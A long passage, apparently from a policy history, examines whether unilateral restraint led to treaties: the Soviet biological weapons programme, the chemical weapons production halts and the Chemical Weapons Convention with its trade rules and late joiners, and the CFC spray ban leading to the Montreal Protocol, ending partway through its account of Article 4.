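Leitenberg and Zilinskas published a long history of the Soviet programme in 2012, based largely on interviews with people who had worked in it. The programme dated from 1928, and by the late 1960s it was doing poorly. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's and then Khrushchev's support, had suppressed the teaching of genetics for decades, so most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Igor Domaradskij, a former weapons scientist, said the military command had considered closing the programme.

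Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov rescued the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West. In 1970 or early 1971 he is said to have written to the Central Committee that the country needed genetic engineering for weapons. He reportedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Smirnov, who ran the programme, made the case inside the defence ministry.

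Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme to the end of 1971. That was nearly five months after the superpowers published their identical drafts and a little over three months before they signed the treaty. The Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and microbiology business but answered to the military.

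The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, spread across several ministries, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. They had used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics and viruses deadlier, but the stockpiled weapons still contained unmodified strains. Nearly all their lines of research followed ones visible in the American programme before 1969. American officials had also helped the Soviet programme by carelessly publishing technical details of American bomblets.

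The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. The wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages, and more than 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The outbreak raised suspicions in the West, as the National Security Archive notes, but no foreign government could inspect the plant. The Soviet Union moved production to Kazakhstan.

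Defectors provided proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute, reached Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek left in 1992 after seventeen years in Biopreparat, and tells his story in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). Defectors' accounts need checking, since they may exaggerate what they knew, and few people in Biopreparat had clearance to learn about decisions at the top. But internal party papers confirm that the Soviet leadership was discussing the programme by November 1986 and that Gorbachev knew about it.

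American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted it and promised to end it, but left the responsible officials in their posts. That September Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories. Talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main laboratories were still closed to visitors. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

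### Why the programme grew

#### Did American restraint invite cheating?

The dates give this idea some support. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion two years after Nixon's announcement, while the United States was destroying its weapons. Zilinskas argues that the General Staff saw great value in weapons that adversaries did not know about and so could not defend against. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists would "string along with the capitalists for a while" and keep building up their forces. A rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would be expected to keep arming while the other side disarms, as the Soviet Union did.

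However, Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, and the American halt is not among them. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov won support by warning that the Americans were applying genetic engineering to weapons. If they had wanted to exploit American restraint, they would have argued that the United States had left the field open. Some officers in the defence ministry already thought biological weapons pointless beside nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Brandt's model predicts this effect when a leader gives up something of little use, but these officers lost the argument.

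#### Would it have grown anyway?

Much of the pressure for expansion had nothing to do with Nixon. The Soviet military habitually copied American technology, and Soviet biologists needed money. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst whom Zilinskas quotes, found a reference to a secret decree that called for Soviet preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme. The decree dates from August 1967, more than two years before the renunciation.

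It is harder to establish how far Soviet officials believed that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Everyone whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed from the secret laboratories had attended briefings where the KGB claimed this, though some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known the American programme had closed, and Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a hidden one. For the people at the top, disbelief in the American renunciation may therefore have been partly a pretext.

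The United States had encouraged Soviet suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the army used a double agent to feed Moscow false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used him to report that a secret offensive programme had survived. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, after continuing through most of the period in which Soviet leaders were deciding what to do.

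Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that a false belief about American anthrax production "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. But Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the convention, and there is no mention of the deception in the party papers from 1986 to 1992. Both judgements can be true if the false reports affected what the Soviet Union produced more than whether it cheated. The decisive papers, from 1969 to 1971, remain secret.

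#### Was the treaty at fault?

A state that suspects a violation of the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among his six factors. Soviet leaders could see from the August 1971 draft that there would be no inspections, and the civilian biotechnology industry gave them plausible cover. The long silence after Sverdlovsk is the best evidence that the lack of inspections mattered.

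The treaty's lack of inspections explains why the Soviet programme was concealed better than it explains why the programme began. Ovchinnikov had begun his campaign before the superpowers agreed on a text. The Soviet Union would also probably have refused a treaty with serious inspections, since it had never accepted more than three a year in the test ban talks. Without a treaty, Moscow would probably still have had a programme, and could have run it more openly. Even after Russia agreed in principle to visits in 1992, its negotiators were able to prevent them.

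The evidence best supports the view that the programme would have grown anyway, for reasons that went well beyond distrust. American restraint may have made a secret arsenal more attractive, but no one has shown that it changed the decision.

### What the deception cost the United States

Nixon had given up the weapons because the United States could deter an attack without them, and the Soviet programme did not change that. Leitenberg found that Soviet aircraft carrying biological weapons could have reached Alaska but no other part of the United States. He found no evidence for reports that Moscow had also put biological agents on intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union also could not use its arsenal to threaten anyone while it denied having one. An American stock of biological weapons would have added little to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

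The danger was greater for America's allies and for its forces in Europe. In a major war, Soviet commanders might have used germs against ports, airfields and supply depots. The Soviet programme also developed weapons against livestock and crops, and Zilinskas judges that NATO countries were poorly prepared to defend against these. Nixon had still allowed defensive research, but scientists could not easily make vaccines without knowing what the Soviets were developing. The United States ran a serious risk if war came, mainly because it was ignorant of Soviet work, and resuming its own production would not have changed that.

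Nixon's hope of stopping the weapons from spreading was only partly fulfilled. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, and it built biological weapons in between. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills. *In Gamble, U.S. Supports Russian Germ Warfare* reports that from 1994 the United States spent $20 million on civilian research by some 2,200 of these scientists at 30 institutes. Leitenberg later found that virtually no weapons expertise had spread from the Soviet programme.

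## Chemical weapons: production halt, convention and late joiners

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons. He kept the existing stock so that American forces could retaliate, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Chemical weapons* explains. The army stopped making chemical munitions at about the same time and did not start again until December 1987. By then the Soviet Union had announced its own halt in production, and ten years later both the United States and Russia belonged to a treaty that bans chemical weapons completely.

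### A halt without an offer

It is unclear whether the United States stopped production to set an example. *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, a case for new weapons from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says the country stopped "in the hope that the Soviet Union would also". But another Heritage paper, *Deterring Chemical War*, says the army wanted to calm public fears about the hazards of its munitions, which it expected new technology to replace. The second explanation fits the events better. In March 1968, nerve agent from an army test in Utah drifted off the site and killed thousands of sheep, and Congress restricted open-air tests and transport the following year.

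The new technology was the binary weapon. The army's old shells and bombs were unitary, meaning they held an already lethal agent. A binary shell carries two less dangerous chemicals that mix in flight to form nerve agent, so it is safer to store and move.

After the halt, the United States still had roughly 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agent, about three fifths of it in bulk containers instead of munitions, and it continued research on binary weapons. The halt therefore lacked the sacrifice and permanence that Bidgood and Revill recommend. A Soviet planner in 1970 would have seen that the United States had kept its full arsenal and was working on better weapons.

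### What the Soviet Union made meanwhile

The Soviet Union kept producing chemical weapons. A plant at Novocheboksarsk, on the Volga, made a Soviet version of the nerve agent VX from 1972 until 1987. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stock any country has declared. About four fifths of it was nerve agent.

Soviet chemists also began a secret programme in the early 1970s to develop a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok ("newcomer"). Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the main institute, revealed it in the Moscow press in 1992, and the authorities arrested him. By his account, the designers wanted agents that were more lethal than VX and hard for Western armies to detect, and they later produced binary versions. Testing continued after the Soviet Union said it no longer made chemical weapons.

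The American halt therefore carried a risk that Washington did not fully understand at the time. NATO could count on American retaliation, but its detectors and treatments were designed for older agents. As with biological weapons, the main danger was not knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing.

### Why Congress paid for binary weapons

The army asked for binary weapons repeatedly from the 1970s, and Congress refused until 1985. Supporters worried that if only the Soviet side used gas in a European war, NATO troops would have to fight in hot, clumsy protective suits while their opponents moved freely. The United States could then accept the handicap, use its ageing chemical stock or escalate to nuclear weapons. Supporters thought modern chemical weapons would force both armies into suits and so remove the advantage of striking first.

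They also argued that restraint had weakened the American position in treaty talks. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, published by the Association of the United States Army in 1986, called the 17-year halt "counterproductive" and said Moscow had little incentive to give up its superiority until the United States rebuilt a credible deterrent.

Opponents replied that the old stock was enough of a deterrent and that new production would damage the talks. In 1983 George H. W. Bush, then vice president, twice broke a Senate tie in favour of the weapons, but the House of Representatives blocked the funding.

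When Congress finally agreed, it attached conditions. According to the Heritage Foundation, Congress withheld $21.7 million for a binary artillery shell until October 1986 and required the Pentagon to meet three conditions first. It also ordered the army to destroy the old unitary weapons. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 1521*, let the Secretary of Defense postpone that destruction if the supply of binary weapons fell badly behind schedule. Congress was therefore paying for a smaller, newer arsenal, and the United States would have destroyed most of its unitary weapons even without a treaty.

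### Whether the halt or its end moved Moscow

Gorbachev announced on 10 April 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. The response gap was more than 17 years, counted from Nixon's statement of November 1969. The United States began assembling binary chemical shells eight months after Gorbachev's announcement, so for a time the Soviet Union was the one practising restraint.

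The dates seem to support the advocates of rearmament. Within two years of the vote in Congress, the Soviet Union had ended production, accepted inspections on demand and revealed the size of its stock. It had certainly noticed the binary programme, as a Soviet polemic of 1984, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, claimed that Washington would spend more than $10 billion on it and build up to five million munitions.

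FAS and a second chronology from FAS list several earlier American steps towards openness that the Soviet Union eventually matched.

| American step | Soviet counterpart | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stops production, 1969 | Announces a halt, April 1987 | More than 17 years |
| Shows foreign diplomats how it would destroy weapons, at Tooele in Utah, November 1983 | Shows munitions and a mobile destruction unit at Shikhany, October 1987 | Nearly 4 years |
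| Gives the Geneva disarmament conference data on its stocks and storage sites, July 1986 | Declares a stock of no more than 50,000 tons, December 1987 | 17 months |

The delays get shorter only because all three ended in the same year, when the Soviet Union was reversing its position on inspections in general. It had declined its invitation to the Tooele workshop in 1983 and dismissed an American draft treaty in 1984. But in September 1986 it accepted inspection of military exercises in Europe, and in December 1987 it signed the INF Treaty, which let American inspectors into its missile bases. The change of Soviet leader explains this pattern better than anything the United States did about chemical weapons.

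A country with 40,000 tonnes of agent in store also gave up little by stopping production. The American threat was still mostly limited to plans. Even in July 1990, only the artillery shell was in production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. The Bigeye bomb had technical problems, and a rocket warhead was still being researched.

The American halt had no visible effect on Soviet production for 17 years. The American decision to resume production may have given Gorbachev another reason to settle, but he was making similar concessions in areas where the United States was not rearming. The decision may also have encouraged the Soviet military to continue its own binary weapons research.

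### From two countries to a worldwide ban

In September 1989, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Wyoming to exchange data on their stocks and allow trial visits to each other's sites. On 1 June 1990, Bush, by now president, and Gorbachev signed a further agreement requiring both countries to stop production, begin destroying their stocks by the end of 1992 and cut them to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. The agreement never entered into force, but the United States stopped making binary weapons in 1990 anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword* gives Congress much of the credit, saying that it had effectively stopped production and deployment of a major weapons system for the first time.

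The United States still planned to keep a small reserve, about 2 per cent of its stock, until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined a worldwide ban. Other governments objected that this would create two classes of member. On 13 May 1991 Bush dropped the plan. He promised that once a treaty took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and would destroy its entire stock within ten years.

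This was a much larger sacrifice than the 1969 halt, and the talks moved faster after it. Negotiators had a final text by September 1992, about 16 months later. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, also says that Bush's concession and a retreat from the American demand for inspections anywhere at any time had put the talks "on the fast track". The pledge fits Bidgood and Revill's advice that a leader seeking a treaty should link its initiative to the negotiations and spell out its future position.

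The chemical weapons case is only a partial test of leader-first restraint because Bush's promise depended on the treaty taking effect. The Soviet Union had already agreed to deep cuts, and it collapsed before the talks ended. Iraq's threat to use gas in the 1991 Gulf War had also reminded other governments why they wanted a ban.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 countries signed it within three days. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, so the treaty gap is 27 years and five months.

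### Trade rules for outsiders

Bush had also proposed in May 1991 that members refuse to trade in weapons-related chemicals with countries that stayed out of the convention. The negotiators adopted a graduated version. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their danger and civilian uses, and the treaty text published by the OPCW sets different rules for each.

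| Schedule | Examples | Rule for trade with non-parties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: agents and close precursors with almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard | No transfers to non-parties | 29 April 1997 |
| 2: chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard | Exports need an end-use certificate for three years, then no exports or imports | Certificates from 29 April 1997, ban from 29 April 2000 |
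| 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Exports need an end-use certificate | 29 April 1997 |

The importing country states the quantity, purpose and final user in an end-use certificate, and promises not to make weapons with the chemical or pass it on. The convention required members to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 chemicals after five years, but they have not agreed on a ban.

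Only the Schedule 2 rule puts much commercial pressure on countries outside the convention. Schedule 1 chemicals have hardly any legitimate market, and outsiders can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals with the right paperwork. The pressure therefore falls mainly on countries with a sizeable chemical industry, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade rules have a broader reach.

Some joining dates suggest that the Schedule 2 deadline mattered. The Arms Control Association lists Azerbaijan's ratification on 29 February 2000, two months before the ban began. Kazakhstan, Colombia and Malaysia joined in March and April. The theory of trade bans predicts such clustering. But none of these countries was known to have chemical weapons, so the rule may only have hurried governments that had no reason to refuse.

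### How the rules pressed the United States

The United States had proposed the trade rules and was the first large country affected by them. It signed the convention in January 1993, but the Senate had not approved it by September 1996, when the Clinton administration postponed a vote it expected to lose.

The Senate could keep the United States out of the convention but could not stop it from taking effect, because ratification by any 65 countries was enough. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set entry into force for 180 days later. American opponents could have blocked the convention for everyone if the negotiators had required ratification by particular countries, including the United States, as the test ban treaty does.

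That prospect alarmed American chemical companies. In the Senate debate of 23 April 1997, a supporter quoted a warning from the heads of 53 large firms that the industry might lose its place as "the world's preferred supplier" if the United States stayed out (Congressional Record, 1997). Many in the industry estimated the loss at $600 million a year. This was only 1 per cent of its $60 billion in exports, but the companies also feared that foreign customers would see them as unreliable.

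The Heritage Foundation suspected that the industry wanted to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, but conceded that American exporters would face stricter limits if the Senate rejected the treaty. Firms had also had years to make the inspections bearable. According to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, the head of their trade association told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' concerns and had helped write and test the inspection rules.

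The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect. Trade was only one reason. The military leadership supported the treaty, which would require Russia to destroy its stock, and a country outside it would have no inspectors and no seat on the OPCW's governing council. Still, the chemical industry lobbied for intrusive inspections that it might have fought, and it would have had much less reason to do so if the country's staying out had cost it nothing.

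China ratified the convention on the same day as the United States, and Pakistan, Iran and Russia followed within nine days of one another that autumn. This looks like an assurance game, in which each state is willing to join if the others do. The nuclear powers have failed to coordinate in this way on the test ban.

### The late joiners

The countries that joined later did so for very different reasons.

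| State | Ratified or acceded | Main inducement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5 November 1997 | American ratification and foreign money for destruction | Declared its stock destroyed in 2017 |
| Libya | 6 January 2004 | Relief from sanctions and isolation, with the Iraq war in the background | Hid some chemical munitions until 2011 |
| Iraq | 13 January 2009 | A new government after the invasion of 2003 | Finished disposing of old remnants in 2018 |
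| Syria | 14 September 2013 | Threat of American air strikes | Kept part of its arsenal and used it |
| Myanmar | 8 July 2015 | Political opening and better relations with the West | The United States said in 2019 that it had not declared a past programme |
| Angola | 16 September 2015 | Diplomacy, with little to give up | No known weapons |

Russian officials had promised to ratify the convention before it took effect, according to a 1996 Los Angeles Times comment piece, *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*. Russia ratified six months after it took effect. The Russian parliament worried about the cost of destroying 40,000 tonnes of agent when the state was nearly bankrupt. Foreign governments helped to pay, and the United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye in the Urals region. In September 2017, Russia announced that it had finished.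 The United States, which had stopped production first, did not finish destroying its own stockpile until July 2023.

Six months after Russia's announcement, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The convention already banned any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its schedules did not name the Novichok agents until members added them in 2019. Funding had evidently paid for the destruction of the stock Russia declared, but it could not eliminate agents that Russia had never declared.

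Libya joined the convention less than three weeks after Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his unconventional weapons programmes. He had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States for months, and sanctions had damaged Libya's economy for years. The fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003 probably added to the pressure. Gaddafi declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, but the government that replaced him in 2011 found filled artillery shells that he had not declared.

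Iraq is not really a case of inducement, because the government that had built and used the weapons no longer existed. UN inspectors had destroyed most of the arsenal in the 1990s, so when the new government joined the convention, it gave up only hazardous remnants.

Angola was the 192nd member, according to The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*. Joining required little of the country, and the delay probably reflects low priority more than reluctance. Since 2003 the OPCW has had a plan to bring in the remaining countries through visits, invitations to its meetings and help with national procedures. This patient diplomacy seems to work with governments that have no weapons to protect.

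Four countries had chemical weapons or their remnants to declare when they joined the convention, and none appears to have joined because of the American example. Payment, relief from sanctions, invasion and the threat of force had more influence. Libya and Syria joined under the heaviest pressure and kept the same rulers, and both concealed weapons afterwards. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a ruler who joins to escape punishment has little reason to be honest once the danger has passed.

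### Syria's accession and what followed

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400, and President Barack Obama prepared air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria's foreign minister said that his country would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, halt production and admit inspectors (McBain, 2013). Syria acceded 24 days after the attack. On 27 September, the OPCW adopted a schedule for destroying the arsenal, and the UN Security Council backed it the same day with resolution 2118. The convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October 2013 (OPCW, 2025).

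The threat led Syria to declare about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed the last of them by June 2014. Diplomacy had achieved nothing comparable in the sixteen years after the convention took effect.

Assad's forces nevertheless kept using gas. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, summarises the OPCW investigation that led to Syria's suspension. In April 2020 investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah twice with sarin and once with chlorine in March 2017. That July the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and anything else it was hiding. Syria did not comply.

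In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia and China voted against. It was the first such penalty imposed on any member, according to Newsday. The suspension left all of Syria's obligations in place but did nothing to make the government meet them.

The threat of force had worked much better for removing Syria's declared stock than for uncovering a hidden one. Once the declared chemicals had left the country, the United States found it harder to justify an attack over gaps in Syria's declaration. It still launched missiles at Syrian targets in April 2017 and April 2018, after further gas attacks, but the declaration remained incomplete.

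After Assad's overthrow in December 2024, Syria's new government opened sites and records to inspectors, and in June 2026 it added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the old declaration. The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised were still unresolved. Members had created a special procedure to reward cooperation before Syria met every condition.

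Destruction is under way. Inspectors verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta reports in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) that on 26 November the state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile.

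Sudan, another member, now faces similar accusations. The OPCW is examining allegations that Sudan's army used chlorine and other chemical weapons in the country's civil war, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Sudan is not on the list of African states that members approved on 24 November 2026 for the council's next term.

### The four states outside

The convention had 193 parties on 15 August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025). Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. The same four countries remained outside the convention after Angola joined in 2015.

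South Sudan sends observers to OPCW meetings, and little more than its own procedures seems to be delaying its accession. North Korea, which many governments believe has a large chemical arsenal, does not answer the organisation's letters. Egypt has long refused to join unless Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel is unwilling to ratify while it distrusts its neighbours' compliance, and Syria's conduct after 2013 can only have strengthened that distrust. The ban on Schedule 2 trade has applied to Egypt and Israel for more than 26 years without changing either country's position.

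The length of the holdout gap depends on which of these countries count as essential members. If Russia was the last essential member, the gap closed in November 1997, after almost 28 years. If Egypt, Israel and North Korea are also essential, the gap is still open after 57 years.

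## Ozone-depleting chemicals and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules

In March 1978 American regulators ordered companies to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the propellant in most spray cans. CFCs are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic, so industry also used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light, and a tonne of CFCs damages it equally wherever the gas is released. The United States therefore could not protect its own people without cuts elsewhere, and other countries gained from the American ban whether or not they copied it.

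### The spray-can ban and who followed

The ban took effect in stages. According to the Environmental Protection Agency notice *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), companies had to stop making CFCs for sprays on 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and stop shipping the cans between states on 15 April 1979. The rules exempted inhalers, some insecticides and a few other products.

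Many customers had already given up CFC sprays before the United States banned them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how Johnson Wax, a large household-products company, announced in 1975 that it would phase out CFC sprays, and other big companies did the same. CFC releases from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. EPA (1993) estimated that the ban cut CFC use in sprays by about 95 per cent and removed nearly half of all American CFC consumption. The hydrocarbon gases that replaced CFCs were cheaper, and OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) estimates that they saved American consumers $165 million a year. The companies that made CFCs bore most of the cost.

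A few countries that used smaller amounts of CFCs took similar steps. EarthSky dates Sweden's ban to 23 January 1978, two months before the American rule. But the CPSC, the American consumer-safety regulator, had announced the American plan in 1977, and Sweden's ban began to take effect only in June 1979. Norway also restricted CFC sprays, and Canada moved from voluntary cuts to regulation.

The main rival, the European Community, used almost as much of these chemicals as the United States but chose a much weaker rule. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required member states to prevent any increase in capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, and to cut the use of these gases in sprays to 30 per cent below the 1976 level by the end of 1981. European industry had already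 cut that use by about 23 per cent before the decision, and the capacity limit still let companies produce more from their existing plants. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) give figures for what followed.

| European Community | 1976, tonnes | 1984, tonnes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in sprays | 176,914 | 114,657 | −35% |
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in foam | 42,154 | 69,445 | +65% |
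| CFC-11 and CFC-12 exported | 83,578 | 103,420 | +24% |
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced | 326,433 | 310,193 | −5% |
| CFC-113 and CFC-114 produced | 23,524 | 53,568 | +128% |

The decision did not cover CFC-113 or CFC-114, whose production grew so fast that total production of the four gases rose by about 4 per cent.

Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other US producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, so the price of CFCs hardly rose in real terms for more than a decade. The American share probably fell mainly because customers at home had stopped buying. European companies kept a business that the Americans had lost, but there is little sign that they expanded because of the ban, even though the pattern resembles the offset in Hoel's model, in which a rival does less because the leader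 has done more. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers sold mostly within their own regions, and European exports grew by only about 20,000 tonnes.

By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in their use in American sprays. The EPA had proposed in 1980 to extend its controls to other uses, but the United States did not go ahead. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for the idea, and new scientific reports lowered the forecast loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent.

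The American example had shown that spray makers could manage without CFCs and even save money. According to Brandt's argument, such a visible cut should have shown other governments that their own cuts would be cheap. The Europeans had that evidence for nearly ten years and did not act on it.

### How governments reached a treaty

Negotiations began in the early 1980s, and each side proposed its own existing rule as the global one. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted limits on particular uses, starting with sprays, while the European Community wanted a limit on production capacity. They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 only committed governments to cooperate on research and to protect the ozone layer by unspecified measures.

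Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. No model had predicted it. Scientists did not yet know whether CFCs were the cause, and the best evidence on that question came from research flights whose results appeared just after governments signed the treaty. The hole nevertheless alarmed the public and restarted the talks. Meanwhile two scientists at DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, calculated that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumption.

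#### What DuPont stood to gain

In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that its commercial interests help to explain the change. CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned the company little, because many rivals could make them and large customers demanded discounts. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the skill and capital to produce them. But nobody would pay such prices while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes by limiting CFCs.

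DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects the common belief that producers already had substitutes waiting. DuPont had identified some candidates in the 1970s, judged them too toxic or too expensive, and dropped the research around 1980. It resumed the work only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. It also did not want deep cuts at first. When governments finished the treaty in September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that there was "no imminent hazard" and no need for reductions imposed by treaty (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*).

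DuPont accepted the treaty anyway because it expected Congress or the EPA to impose stricter rules. The EPA said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A US-only law would have repeated what happened in 1978, when US companies lost business and their European competitors did not.

#### The threat of American trade law

In early 1987 the senators John Chafee and Max Baucus introduced bills that would have cut American CFC production without waiting for a treaty and restricted imports from countries without similar controls. The bills gave European and Japanese exporters a reason to prefer an agreement they could help write. They never became law, and European governments were also responding to the ozone hole and to public opinion at home, so it is hard to measure how much the bills influenced them. The effect on American companies is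 clearer. DeSombre writes that they preferred uniform international rules to the stricter domestic ones that otherwise seemed inevitable.

#### A baseline that favoured the latecomers

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. It also froze production and consumption of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Each country had to cut from its own 1986 level, so the United States got no credit for its earlier spray ban. Wirth (1986), speaking for environmental groups at the talks in December 1986, had asked that countries without spray bans make proportionally larger reductions.

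The uniform rule favoured the European Community, where sprays still accounted for about 47 per cent of sales of the four main CFCs in 1984. Europe could achieve most of a 50 per cent cut by giving up this use, which the United States had almost abandoned by 1979. American companies had to make their cuts in refrigeration, foam and electronics, where substitutes were harder to find. A leader that acts early therefore risks a later treaty measuring everyone's cuts from a date after it has made its own.

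#### Faster imitation once substitutes were on sale

In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its vice-presidents had argued that another producer would otherwise make the announcement first and take the credit. The treaty's members agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000.

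In early 1992 President Bush said the United States would complete its phase-out by the end of 1995, and in November the protocol's members adopted the same date for all industrial countries. Several European governments were already planning early phase-outs, so he was not far ahead of them. Still, the contrast with 1978 was sharp, partly because the large chemical companies now had substitutes to sell, and DuPont had encouraged the EPA to hurry. The protocol's procedure also helped, because a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member six months later without new ratification.

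### Bringing the protocol into force

The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. It first needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Unlike the test ban treaty, which lists 44 states that must ratify, the protocol did not require any particular country to ratify, but the largest consumers mattered most. In the OECD's figures for 20 countries and regions, the United States used about 32 per cent of the 1986 total and the European Community about 30 per cent. If either had stayed out, almost all the other consumers would have had to join. China used only about 4 per cent and India 0.2 per cent, so neither could have kept the treaty from taking effect.

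The response gap, measured from the American rule of March 1978, was two years if it ends with the European decision of 1980 and nine and a half years if it ends with the signing of the protocol. The signing is the better comparison because the 1980 decision left most European spray use in place. The treaty gap was ten years and nine months.

### Article 4, step by step

Article 4 of the protocol governs trade with non-parties. Its rules took effect gradually, and negotiators designed some of them as threats they might never need to carry out.

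1. From 1 January 1990, members could not import the listed CFCs and halons from non-parties.
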